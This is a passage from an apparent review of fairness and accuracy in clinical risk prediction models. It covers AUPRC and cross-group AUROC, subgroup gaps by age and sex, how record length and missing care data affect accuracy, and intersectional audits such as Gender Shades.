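Many researchers summarize precision with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The curve plots precision against the true positive rate at every threshold. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 in any group, but they give an AUPRC equal to the base rate, so a group with a higher death rate has a higher baseline AUPRC.

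AUPRC can also cause trouble when developers use it to choose between models. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, wrote both measures in the same form. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen person with the outcome, and let E be the average over all such people:

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(t) / share of people scoring above t]

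Unlike the AUROC, the AUPRC divides by the share of people who score above the threshold t. Few people score above a very high t, so a false alarm near the top of the ranking counts for much more than one near the bottom. McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as two people next to each other in the ranking who are in the wrong order. Correcting any such mistake raises the AUROC by the same amount, but it raises the AUPRC more if the mistake is near the top.

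People from the group with the higher base rate tend to rank near the top by predicted risk. McDermott and colleagues proved that if a model is calibrated for the group with the lower base rate, and that base rate is low enough, the mistake whose correction raises AUPRC the most will almost certainly involve two people from the other group. A developer who keeps picking the model with the best overall AUPRC will therefore tend to improve predictions for the group with the higher base rate.

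One simulation used two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%. Each step shuffled the ranking slightly in 15 random ways and kept the best version. When AUROC was used to choose the best version, both groups improved together. When AUPRC was used, the AUROC of the 5% group rose and that of the 1% group fell. The same study then trained models on four real datasets, including hospital records, and compared groups by sex and race. Choosing by AUPRC favoured the group with the higher base rate where the groups' base rates were far apart, but the results were mixed where they were close. The risk of unfairness is therefore greatest in comparisons between groups such as age bands, where death rates can differ many times over.

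The AUPRC is suitable when false alarms do a lot of harm, misses do little and fairness between groups isn't a concern, because it gives the most weight to mistakes among the highest-scored cases. McDermott and colleagues reject the common claim that it is the better measure whenever outcomes are rare.

### Rankings between groups

The AUROC has a blind spot of its own, as the first section explained: a perfect AUROC within each sex does not show how women rank against men. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed a measure that detects this, the cross-group AUROC or xAUC:

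xAUC(a, b) = the chance that a random person from group a with the outcome has a higher score than a random person from group b without it

The calculation is the same as for the AUROC, except that the two people in each pair come from different groups. This gives two values, depending on which group the person with the outcome comes from, and the difference between them shows which group the ranking favors.

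Kallus and Zhou tried this on 4,658 people from the Framingham study, a long-running American study of heart disease. A simple model predicted who would develop coronary heart disease within ten years. Its AUROC was 0.768 for both sexes, so an ordinary breakdown by sex would show no gap. But men who developed the disease ranked above women who didn't in 79.5% of pairs, while women who developed it ranked above men who didn't in 73.7%. If a clinic offered preventive care to the highest-ranked people first, women who were going to fall ill would be more likely than such men to be placed behind someone of the opposite sex who wasn't.

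The difference was much larger among the Broward County defendants, using a model trained for the study. Within groups, the model did slightly better for Black defendants, with an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.70 for White defendants. Yet when a Black defendant who did not reoffend was paired with a White defendant who reoffended violently, the Black defendant had the safer score only 60% of the time. When the White defendant was the one who did not reoffend, the figure was 81%. This matters because the makers of COMPAS, the commercial risk score used in the county, had cited similar AUROCs within groups as evidence that their product was fair.

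Accurate risks can produce a big xAUC gap too. In the two-age example, an old person who dies ranks above a young survivor 98% of the time, but a young person who dies ranks above an old survivor only 39% of the time. This gap arises even though the model is perfect given its information, because young people who die usually did have a lower risk than old people who survive. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that when base rates differ, anyone who objects to an xAUC gap assumes that members of both groups should face similar chances of being misranked despite their different risks. Men tend to develop heart disease earlier than women, so accurate risks would produce at least part of the Framingham gap.

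Rescaling one group's scores can remove the xAUC gap. In the Framingham data, this brought the two values to 0.761 and 0.758 and hardly changed the overall AUROC. But if the original scores were calibrated, the rescaled ones no longer are. An xAUC gap is most useful as a reason to check whether the scores are too low for one of the groups.

### Recent results by age

Three studies report lower scores for older people, but their interpretations of the pattern differ greatly. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (Shafiq, Dang and colleagues, 2026) presents PRISM, a model that reads emergency patients' laboratory values, heart traces and other records and answers 1,443 yes/no questions about their diagnoses and survival. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction* (Pall, Yadav and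 colleagues, 2026) tests a diabetes model on almost 1.3 million respondents to an American telephone survey. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can list a patient's diagnoses using only the record at hospital admission.

| Task | Measure | Youngest group | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency outcomes (PRISM) | AUROC | 0.93 (under 40) | 0.87 (85 and over) |
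| Diabetes | AUROC | 0.74 (18–39) | 0.61 (60 and over) |
| Diagnosis, model trained for the task | F1 | 0.80 (18–40) | 0.72 (76 and over) |
| Diagnosis, general model (Nemotron) | F1 | 0.49 (18–40) | 0.35 (76 and over) |

PRISM's AUROC falls with each older age band, across five bands, while the event rate, the share of questions with the answer "yes", rises from 27% to 60%. For each question the researchers kept every "yes" and drew an equal number of "no" answers at random, so the event rate mainly reflects which patients supplied the positive cases and isn't a population base rate. The correlation between event rate and AUROC was −0.78 across the age, sex and ethnicity groups, excluding Hispanic patients, whose result was very uncertain. A higher event rate alone can't lower AUROC, so the lower scores would have to come from a narrower spread of risk among older patients, from harder questions,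 or from a model that really is worse for them.

Shafiq and colleagues describe the results as evidence of neither a disparity nor equal performance, and note that the confidence intervals of almost all the groups overlap. They are right not to call the trend bias, but they are a little too cautious about it, because five equally good results would fall in descending order by chance only about once in 120 times. The average calibration error also rises with age, from 0.10 to 0.17, which a narrow spread of risk would not cause. But the artificial mix of "yes" and "no" answers affects calibration as well, so the figures don't show how accurate the predicted risks would be for ordinary patients.

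Pall and colleagues are far less cautious, calling the age gap "severe bias" and finding it paradoxical that the people at highest risk get the worst predictions. Infra-marginality makes this much less paradoxical. The model uses only eight facts about a person, and age has the most influence on its predictions, so comparing people within an age band removes most of age's predictive value. Body mass index is the second most influential predictor, and the AUROC also falls as risk rises across BMI groups, from 0.735 for people of normal weight to 0.698 for people with obesity. Sex has little influence, and the gap between men and women is small. Splitting people by the model's best predictors should produce roughly this pattern.

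The data therefore don't establish bias against older people, though they show that the model is of little use for deciding which people over 60 to test. The researchers suggest separate models for different age groups, but they didn't train one to see whether it could beat the AUROC of 0.607 among the over-60s. They also don't report calibration by age. For the tenth of people with the highest predicted risks, the model predicted a risk of more than 50%, but the survey recorded diabetes in 40% to 45%. Many people in that tenth are probably old. If the model overestimates risk specifically for older people, that would be a better reason for concern than the low AUROC.

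Li and colleagues tested four systems on the diagnosis task using F1, which combines precision with the share of true diagnoses found. All four did worse on the oldest patients than on the youngest, including three that had no training on this dataset. The paper reports this trend without adjusting for anything and doesn't call it bias. Li and colleagues suggest that full agreement is harder for older patients because they have more diagnoses to find, 1.72 on average against 1.42 for the youngest.

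That explanation fits the paper's own trained model, which lists only about 1.2 diagnoses per patient and so misses some when a patient has more. It fits the general models less well. They tend to list too many diagnoses, so their extra guesses should have more chances to match when a patient has more diagnoses. Yet Nemotron's F1 fell by 30% from the youngest group to the oldest, while the trained model's fell by only 10%.

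A real weakness may be part of the cause. A clinician who reviewed 1,000 of the project's machine-written explanations noticed that they sometimes focused on long-standing conditions instead of the acute problem. For a confused patient with cirrhosis, for example, the explanation centered on the cirrhosis rather than the brain disturbance it had caused. Older patients have more long-standing conditions, so this fault would probably affect them more. Comparing old and young patients with equally long medical histories could test this.

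### Recent results by sex

Gaps between men and women are usually smaller, partly because their base rates are closer. PRISM's AUROC was 0.92 for women and 0.90 for men, with overlapping intervals. In the diabetes study it was 0.712 for women and 0.723 for men, and Pall and colleagues treat the two as equal because their significance test gave p = 0.142. But their confidence intervals are only 0.004 wide and don't overlap, which implies a p-value far below 0.001, so the intervals and the reported p-value can't both be right. With more than a million people, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so the size of the gap is a better guide, and 0.011 is small.

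*Assessing sex-based fairness across patient-level prediction models* (Markus, 2025) used Dutch primary care records to predict dementia within five years and readmission to hospital within 30 days. AUROC was similar for men and women in both tasks, but error rates differed at the same thresholds. Markus considers unequal error rates less fair and concludes that discrimination and calibration are not enough to assess a model.

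Hospitals readmitted 12.2% of the men and 9.8% of the women, and the model had lower true and false positive rates for women. A well-calibrated model would also have lower rates for women, because fewer of them would be above any given threshold. Dementia was also slightly less common among women (2.1% against 2.5%), but on that task the model tended to give them higher risks, and its true and false positive rates were higher for them. This suggests the predicted risks are too high for women or too low for men, although chance may have played a part because the test set had only about 180 cases of dementia.

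A calibration curve for each sex would help to show whether the predicted risks are right for men and for women. Markus gives only the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), which depends heavily on the base rate. A model that gave everyone in a group the same risk, equal to the base rate π, would have a Brier score of π(1 − π). For readmission, that is 0.107 for men and 0.088 for women. The better of the two models tested scored 0.104 for men and 0.086 for women. The difference between the sexes is almost entirely due to the base rate, so we can learn very little from the scores about whether the predicted risks are right for either sex.

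Roller and colleagues define bias most broadly, as a difference in performance between groups, so any real gap counts as bias, whatever its cause. Their model's AUPRC for predicting deaths in intensive care was 0.65 for men and 0.57 for women. A lower base rate can't explain the women's lower score, since a slightly higher share of women died (12% against 11%). But the paper's test found no significant difference between the sexes, so the data don't establish a real gap or its cause.

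The difference by race was significant, with an AUPRC of 0.62 for White patients and 0.45 for Black patients. Death rates were 11% for White patients and 9% for Black patients. By the formula for precision, that difference in death rates would lower a precision of 0.62 only to about 0.57, so most of the gap in AUPRC must have another source. The AUROC was also lower for Black patients, at 0.86 against 0.89. The comparison by race is better evidence of a real difference in performance than any of the comparisons by sex, but it depends on just 24 deaths among Black patients in the test set.

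## What sequence length measures and why accuracy varies with it

People differ in how much recorded history a model has for them, and this also affects how accurate its predictions are. A longer record gives the model more information, but people with long records tend to be sicker, and some models handle long inputs badly. Accuracy can therefore rise or fall with sequence length. The meaning of a breakdown by length depends on what the researchers counted to measure length, and on whether they compared different people or varied the amount of history for the same people.

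### Four meanings of length

The length of a record can mean the years it covers, the number of events in it, the number of contacts with health services, or how much of it fits into the model's context window. A record can be long by one of these measures and short by another. A week in intensive care can produce hundreds of events in a single contact, while someone who sees a doctor once a year for 20 years has 20 contacts and perhaps not many more than 20 events.

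In *CEHR-BERT*, Pang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) counted both visits and records for 2.4 million patients of a New York hospital. The median patient had 5 visits and 24 records. The averages were about three times as high, at 14 and 76, because a few patients had extremely long histories (the longest had 31,226 records). The model's 300-token window held the full history of more than 90% of patients. But the rest, whose histories would be cut short, probably include many of the sickest patients.

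Models also differ in which events they drop when a sequence is too long. life2vec drops the earliest events, whereas *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model* (Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues, 2026) kept the earliest 8,000 tokens during training and dropped any later ones. That seems a poor choice for predicting what happens next, but it hardly matters here because 99.97% of the sequences fit within the limit.

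Token counts from different models aren't comparable. life2vec's window holds eight years of most people's records. A cancer model described below encodes each event in far more detail, so a similar number of tokens (2,000) covers half a year on average.

Studies often exclude people with the shortest records. Aratake and colleagues excluded patients with fewer than two diagnosis or medication codes, and the life2vec study excluded people with fewer than 12 income records. No breakdown of such a model's performance can show how well it predicts for the people with the least history.

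### Why accuracy can rise or fall with length

A longer record can reveal things that a short one misses, such as a blood count that has been falling slowly for three years. It also makes a missing diagnosis better evidence that the person never had the disease. Many models treat any diagnosis missing from the record as a disease the person doesn't have. If the data begin only last year, these models can't distinguish someone who had a heart attack five years ago from someone who never had one. Statisticians call this left-censoring.

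Longer records can also make predictions less accurate. People with long records are often ill, and if nearly all of them have a high risk, they are hard to rank, as the previous section explained. Hospitals copy chronic diagnoses from one visit to the next, partly for billing, and the copies can crowd more useful events out of a small context window. Truncation removes part of any history that doesn't fit. Even when the whole history fits, language models sometimes fail to use facts in the middle of a long input.

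These possible causes need different remedies. A larger window helps with truncation and crowding, but it can't widen the spread of risk among people who are all seriously ill. It may also make the relevant facts harder for a language model to find.

### Comparing people and cutting records

Researchers can study the effect of sequence length by comparing people who have short records with people who have long ones, or by hiding part of each long record and scoring the model again on the same people.

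A made-up example shows why the results can disagree. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.75 for people with short records and 0.72 for people with long records. Long records seem to do slight harm. The researchers then cut the long records to the most recent year, and the AUROC for those people drops to 0.66. The difference between the two groups splits into two parts:

0.72 − 0.75 = (0.72 − 0.66) + (0.66 − 0.75)

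The +0.06 is the effect of the extra history, because the people, their outcomes, the base rate and the date of prediction are the same in both scores and only the record differs. The −0.09 is the difference between the two groups of people when the model has only a short record for each. It includes differences in illness, age, base rate and spread of risk. Comparing the two groups gives only the total of −0.03, so it can't isolate the effect of length. life2vec's breakdown by length also compared different people, so its flat result could be the sum of two opposite effects.

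Cutting records also has limits. It measures how much extra history improves predictions for people who have it, and people with short records might gain more or less. A cut record may also differ from a naturally short one because it can include a follow-up visit without the diagnosis that led to it. A model trained on full records may predict poorly from such fragments. Researchers can retrain the model for each length, but they then measure how well a model can predict with that much history, rather than how well the existing model predicts with less.

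### What happens when researchers cut records short

*TrajOnco* (Zeng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used general-purpose language models, with no training on the task, to estimate the risk of a cancer diagnosis one year ahead. The models process a record in chunks and pass on a running summary. For lung cancer, the researchers tested the system on 500 patients and 500 controls of the same sex and similar age. They kept only the most recent part of each record, up to a token limit. When they raised the limit from 2,000 to 256,000 tokens, the average history grew from 0.5 to 5.7 years and the AUROC rose from 0.614 to 0.789.

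This is strong evidence that history helps with this task, though some of the gain may come from record length rather than the content of the older events. Most records are about equally long under a limit of 2,000 tokens, but under a limit of 256,000 their length shows which patients have used a lot of health care. If future cancer patients already had longer records than the controls, the model could use length itself to predict cancer.

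An older experiment found much smaller effects. Hardin and Reps (2021), in *Evaluating the impact of covariate lookback times*, predicted stroke, gastrointestinal bleeding, diabetes and kidney impairment in people starting blood pressure drugs. They used five American databases and trained new models for each of seven look-back periods, from 14 days to all available time. The largest change was in predicting diabetes among people aged 65 and over, where the AUROC rose from 0.593 to 0.631. Extending the look-back period beyond one year generally added little.

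The two studies contradict each other less than they appear to. Hardin and Reps's models could use age and sex at every look-back period, so even the 14-day models had some information to predict from. Zeng and colleagues had matched patients and controls on age and sex, so their system had to rely almost entirely on the record. Hardin and Reps also used simple models that mostly captured whether an event had occurred, not how a condition developed.

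The value of old events also depends on the task. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025) tests language models that turn a patient's record into a list of numbers for use in prediction. The AUROCs for one of them were as follows:

| History used | Hospital operations | Laboratory results | New diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.772 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
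| One year | 0.781 | 0.766 | 0.724 |
| One week | 0.812 | 0.801 | 0.700 |
| One day | 0.817 | 0.796 | 0.720 |
| One hour | 0.771 | 0.674 | 0.599 |

For hospital operations tasks, such as predicting whether a patient will stay a long time, the last day of history gave the best predictions. Adding years of earlier history made the predictions worse, even though a perfect model could have ignored it. The full record did best only on new diagnoses, but the confidence intervals there are wide, and the full record's interval overlaps with the one for a single week.

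The best cutoff can vary between models that do the same task. In *Trajectory-guided discharge stratification for heart failure* (2025), one model did best with three years of history, another with one year, and a third with as much history as would fit in its 512-token window.

To isolate the effect of sequence length, researchers have to cut the oldest events from the record and keep the date of prediction fixed. Hiding the latest events also means predicting further ahead, which is harder however long the record is. *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma* describes a test in which researchers hid the last six months to four years before a liver cancer diagnosis. The model's AUROC fell, but the test doesn't separate the effect of a shorter record from that of predicting further ahead.

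### Context Clues: the window and the patient

*Context Clues* (Wornow, Bedi and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of context windows for health records, makes both kinds of comparison. The researchers trained 16 models on the records of 2.5 million patients, with windows from 512 to 16,384 tokens, and tested them on 14 tasks, such as predicting a transfer to intensive care, an abnormal blood test or a new diagnosis of lupus. Each model read the most recent events that fit into its window. The average patient had 1,364 events, so the smallest window held little more than a third of an average-length record.

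The window results come from giving models more or less history for the same patients. Two of the four model designs, Mamba and Llama, improved with longer windows. Hyena got much worse beyond about 4,000 tokens, and the results for GPT were unclear. The best model, Mamba with 16,384 tokens, had an average AUROC of 0.807, compared with 0.777 for the best earlier model, which had a window of 512. The 0.03 gain isn't due only to the longer window, because the two models also differ in design.

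The results about the patient come from dividing people into quarters by how repetitive and how irregular their records were. Repetition is the share of events that occur more than once, and irregularity is measured by how much the time between consecutive events varies. Both differ from length, though very short records have little room for repetition. The table gives Brier scores (lower is better) for the quarters with the least and most irregular records.

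| Model | Window | Least irregular | Most irregular | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier best model | 512 | 0.0683 | 0.0777 | 14% |
| Llama | 512 | 0.0694 | 0.0749 | 8% |
| Llama | 4,096 | 0.0664 | 0.0740 | 11% |
| Mamba | 1,024 | 0.0693 | 0.0764 | 10% |
| Mamba | 16,384 | 0.0641 | 0.0723 | 13% |

Wornow and colleagues highlight the 14% difference, which is for the earlier model. The differences for repetition were larger, about 23% to 24% for all five models.

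They conclude that models with longer windows are more robust to irregular records. This is true in that a longer window improved the scores in every quarter, but it helped patients with regular records more, so the gap between the quarters grew for both Mamba and Llama.

The gap may come mostly from a difference in base rates rather than from irregularity. Wornow and colleagues compare Brier scores without adjusting for the base rate, the same problem as in the readmission example in the previous section. Base rates of 7.4% and 8.5% would be enough to produce a 14% difference, so the gap could arise just from people with irregular or repetitive records being slightly sicker.

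A third analysis has a similar weakness. Later events in a record were harder for the models to predict than earlier ones, the opposite of what usually happens with ordinary text. The suggested reason is that illness becomes more complex with age. But only people with long records have a 5,000th event, so comparing early and late positions also partly compares different people. The difficulty starts to rise within the first hundred tokens, though, where fewer people's records have ended, so the mix of people may not explain all of the increase.

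### Language models and long records

When a language model answers questions about a record, the hard part is often finding the evidence. *ObGynLongBench* (Xiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 1,500 multiple-choice questions about decisions in pregnancy care, based on the records of 976 patients at one hospital. The full histories averaged about 31,000 tokens. Each model answered the same questions with only the relevant evidence, with all records from the day of the decision, and with the full history up to that day. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

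| Model | Relevant evidence | Same-day records | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 79.1 | 67.1 | 68.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.4 | 62.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.3 | 58.4 | 61.8 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 64.0 | 48.1 | 41.3 |

Every model did worse with the full history than with the evidence alone, by 8 to 23 percentage points. The full history contains all the evidence, so the loss must come from failing to find or use it. But 14 of the 17 models did better with the full history than with the same-day records, which often lack something the answer depends on. The three exceptions were all medical models. Xiang and colleagues write that models with context windows under 256,000 tokens did worse with the full history than with the same-day records, but two general models with windows of 131,000 tokens did better. All 17 are small or low-cost models, and stronger ones may lose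 less.

Accuracy with the full history also fell steadily across four groups of cases, ordered from the shortest records to the longest. This is weaker evidence about the effect of length because the groups contain different cases. Records grow as a pregnancy advances, so longer records tend to involve later decisions, which may be harder. In a separate check, a language model rated how well the answers used the relevant evidence, and these ratings also fell with length. A better test would compare accuracy across the four groups when only the relevant evidence is provided. If that accuracy also fell, it would mean that the questions about longer records are harder.

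Searching the same records step by step recovered part of the loss. Three models averaged 59.6% when they read the full history at once and 64.2% when they worked as agents, searching for what the question required. Retrieving the passages most similar to the question gave 58.9% with about a seventh of the text.

Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, found a similar decline in accuracy on questions about 183 breast cancer patients. From the shortest quarter of records to the longest, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B fell from 96.4% to 93.8%, and that of a much smaller model from 61.3% to 40.6%. The researchers caution that the quarters also contain different patients and questions. But those differences can't explain why Llama-Poro-2-70B, a model adapted to Finnish, fell from 92.6% to 6.2%, because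 several other models answered more than 90% of the questions about the longest records correctly. Those records exceeded Llama-Poro-2-70B's context window.

The same reasoning applies to *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026), which compared several ways of using one language model on the same blood cancer patients. Between the shortest and longest records, agreement with experts fell by 19.6 percentage points when the model read as much of the record as fit into its context window, but by only 7.1 points when it searched the record as an agent. If long records were just harder cases, agreement should have fallen about equally with both methods. But the group with the longest records had only ten patients, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

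In these question-answering tasks, the answer is usually somewhere in the record, and the other entries only make it harder to find. Predicting death or disease is different because no single entry contains the answer, and old events can each add a little information. Falling accuracy in question answering is therefore a poor guide to how longer records affect a model like life2vec.

### Record length by ethnicity, sex and age

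Record length can produce accuracy gaps between demographic groups if it affects accuracy and differs between those groups. *Foresight* (Kraljevic, Bean and colleagues, 2022), which describes an early model of patient histories, gives unusually detailed figures on this. The researchers extracted medical concepts such as disorders, symptoms and drugs from the notes of a London general hospital (King's College Hospital) and a London mental health service (South London and Maudsley). The table gives the average number of concepts per patient, with the average years between first and last admission in brackets.

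| Group | General hospital | Mental health service |
|---|---|---|
| White | 86 (3.4) | 357 (6.7) |
| Black | 77 (4.7) | 524 (8.9) |
| Asian | 80 (3.6) | 361 (6.9) |
| Ethnicity unknown | 55 (2.1) | 92 (1.6) |
| Women | 74 (3.5) | 369 (6.8) |
| Men | 78 (3.2) | 404 (7.0) |
| Aged 18–30 | 43 (2.8) | 359 (3.6) |
| Over 64 | 122 (3.4) | 321 (7.7) |

At the general hospital, Black patients' records covered more years than White patients' records but contained fewer concepts. At the mental health service, Black patients' records were longer by both measures. So the mix of people with "short records" can depend on the hospital and on whether researchers count years or concepts. The choice of measure also matters for age. At the general hospital, patients over 64 had almost three times as many concepts as those aged 18 to 30, but only slightly more years. Grouping patients by number of concepts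 would therefore partly group them by age, while grouping them by years would do so much less. Differences between men and women were small.

Foresight handled at most 256 concepts at a time, and the researchers split longer histories into pieces. At the mental health service, a 256-concept window covered 72% of the average White patient's history but only 49% of the average Black patient's.

Patients with no recorded ethnicity had the shortest histories of any ethnic category in the table, and they made up 22% of the training data at the general hospital. Dropping them from a breakdown by ethnicity therefore excludes many of the people with the least history. Kraljevic and colleagues don't report accuracy by group, so we can't tell whether the differences in history length affected predictions. An analyst could test this by shortening the longer group's records to match the shorter group's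 and checking how much of any performance gap disappears.

### Access to care and missing records

A short record can mean that someone is healthy, or that they couldn't get care. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) separated the two by comparing health records with surveys of 134,513 participants in All of Us, an American research program. People who had delayed care or struggled to afford it reported more illness than others, but their records were missing an average of 2.0 of the conditions they reported, compared with 1.7 for everyone else. Among people who reported high blood pressure, the diagnosis was missing for 47% of those with poor access and 41% of the rest.

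The researchers then trained a model to predict who would develop type 2 diabetes within two years. It identified 66.4% of new cases among people with good access, 58.2% among those with cost problems and 57.0% among those who had delayed care. Adding self-reported conditions raised the figure for people with cost problems to 69.4% and nearly closed the gap. This suggests that missing information was part of the cause.

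The evidence that poor access leaves gaps in records is solid, but the size of its effect on predictions is uncertain. AUROCs did not differ significantly between the groups, and the model had slightly fewer false alarms among people with poor access. Generally lower risk scores would produce the same pattern, and people with poor access were also younger. Only 0.6% of the 52,046 people in this part of the study, or about 310, developed diabetes. Even if half of them were in one group, the 95% interval for that group's true positive rate would be about 15 percentage points wide. The published intervals are only about 1.4 points wide, so they must leave out much of the uncertainty.

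### When a model learns how the data were collected

Delphi-2M is an example of a model that can learn from such gaps. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict the rates of more than 1,000 diseases (*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*). The diagnoses came from questionnaires, family doctors, hospitals and registers, but not every source was available for every person and period. When someone's hospital data were missing, their record lacked all the diagnoses that hospitals usually make.

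Delphi-2M learned this pattern. Hospitals record 93% of cases of septicaemia, a dangerous infection of the blood, and the model predicts it at eight times the rate in people who have any other hospital record as in people who have none. For diseases found only in hospital records, the predicted rate is ten times as high on average. Some of this difference is medically reasonable, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues conclude that some of it comes from how the study assembled its data. If a person's hospital records were never linked, the model may predict a low risk of septicaemia because the study would have been unlikely to record it.

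A model that uses this shortcut would score well on an ordinary test. If the test data have the same gaps as the training data, people without hospital data will rarely have a recorded case of septicaemia, so the low predictions will look correct. Breaking down the same data by sequence length wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the missing diagnoses affect the outcomes as well as the inputs.

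Recruitment causes another bias. People joined UK Biobank mostly between the ages of 40 and 70. Their records cover earlier years of life, but nobody in the data died before joining, so the data contain too few deaths and too few cases of diseases that kill quickly. Participants were also wealthier and better educated than the general population. Because few people had reached 80, the researchers don't consider the model reliable beyond that age. Differences between age bands would therefore reflect these effects of recruitment as well as the effects of age.

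Shmatko and colleagues also compared results by ethnicity and deprivation. Delphi-2M reproduced the recorded pattern of lower disease rates among White participants and higher rates among poorer ones. However, recorded rates are wrong wherever doctors miss diagnoses more often in one group. For each disease, they also tested whether the AUROC differed between subgroups by more than chance, and they published a list of diseases for which the model may be biased. The test corrects for the many comparisons and leaves out age and sex brackets with fewer than six cases. It avoids most false alarms but can easily miss real gaps, so a disease's absence from the list is only weak evidence of equal performance.

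Testing a model on data collected in a different way is a better check for shortcuts. The researchers applied Delphi-2M without retraining to 1.93 million people in Danish registers. The average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank, and some of the drop could be due to the lack of Danish data on smoking, alcohol and weight. Most of what the model learned evidently carries over to another country. But an average over hundreds of diseases could hide a large drop for the diseases that depend most on hospital records, and AUROC would not show whether predicted rates were several times too high or too low.

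## Small groups and intersectional groups

The General Motors case in the first section showed that a breakdown by one attribute at a time can hide a problem affecting people with a particular combination of attributes. To find such problems, analysts have to split people into smaller groups, but the scores of very small groups depend mostly on chance.

### Failures that single-attribute breakdowns miss

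Suppose 400 people die, 100 in each of four groups, and a model flags these numbers of them:

| | Under 60 | 60 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 90 | 50 | 140 of 200 |
| Women | 50 | 90 | 140 of 200 |
| Total | 140 of 200 | 140 of 200 | 280 of 400 |

The true positive rate is 0.70 for men, for women, for younger people and for older people. Separate breakdowns by sex and by age would show no difference in this rate, yet the model misses half of the deaths among older men and younger women.

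If a developer trains a model to have equal error rates for men and women, and for young and old, training can meet both conditions by shifting errors into particular combinations of sex and age. Michael Kearns and colleagues named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to get a desired result, though it can happen without bad intent. They therefore proposed auditing a model across a very large family of subgroups instead of a few chosen in advance.

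It is hard to decide how many attributes to combine, because each one multiplies the number of groups. Ten yes/no attributes define 1,024 groups. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 groups for a plausible European audit with three yes/no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, excluding age. In the extreme case, each group contains one person, and the model's accuracy for that group is either 0 or 1.

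### Gender Shades and later audits

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) is the best-known intersectional breakdown. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify a face as male or female. Existing test sets contained few dark-skinned women (about 22 of the 500 people in one), so the researchers collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist gave the final rating of each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into lighter and darker halves. The table shows the error rates as percentages.

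| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker skin | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter skin | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

(The paper defines its error rate as one minus precision, but its other figures fit these numbers only if they are the share of each group that the program got wrong.)

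The Face++ results are the clearest. The program did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, so the whole difference between skin types came from women, which the rows for skin type don't show. Adding the separate effects of sex and skin type also greatly underestimates the error rate for darker-skinned women. Starting from the 0.8% error rate for lighter-skinned men, being a woman adds 5.2 points and having darker skin subtracts 0.1, which predicts 5.9% for darker-skinned women, but the actual rate was 34.5%.

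The single-attribute results already showed large gaps, so this was not quite gerrymandering, but they understated the problem and partly misplaced it. Chance can't explain IBM's 34.7% error rate on darker-skinned women. The test set had about 271 of them, so the 95% interval is only about 6 points either way. Photo quality differed between countries, but Buolamwini and Gebru found the same pattern in the South African photographs alone, where quality was consistent. In those photographs, all of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women.

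Publishing the results seems to have had an effect. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the three companies again and found that their overall error had fallen by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. But Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out, had error rates of 31% and 23% for darker-skinned women. In *Saving Face* (2020), a later audit that used photographs of celebrities, the gap between the best and worst groups was 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, but 19 points for Clarifai, which was not in the earlier audits.

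The same audit found large gaps in other tasks at Microsoft and Amazon, so the companies had mainly fixed the task that auditors had publicly tested. Face recognition, which matches a face to an identity, is tested separately, and a later section covers current results.

Intersectional groups can also include non-demographic attributes. *CIFA* (2026), a method for auditing face analysis, also splits demographic groups by features of the image. For a health model, the equivalent would be to split age bands by the length of people's records.

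### What splitting costs

Because a true positive rate counts only people with the outcome, a group of 4,000 people with 40 deaths provides just 40 observations. If the model finds 70% of the deaths, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is:

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 40) = 0.072

The 95% interval is about twice that on each side, or ±0.14. Halving the interval takes four times as many deaths.

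Chance gaps between the best and worst groups tend to grow as more groups are compared. Suppose twelve groups, the number in life2vec's breakdown by age and sex, have 40 deaths each and the same true rate of 0.70. The best and worst groups would still differ by about 0.24 on average. An analyst who tested those two groups against each other would get a p-value of about 0.02 and might report a significant disparity. That p-value is misleading because twelve groups form 66 pairs, and the analyst chose the most extreme pair after seeing the results. The simplest correction divides the significance level by the number of pairs, which raises the gap needed for significance to about 0.35.

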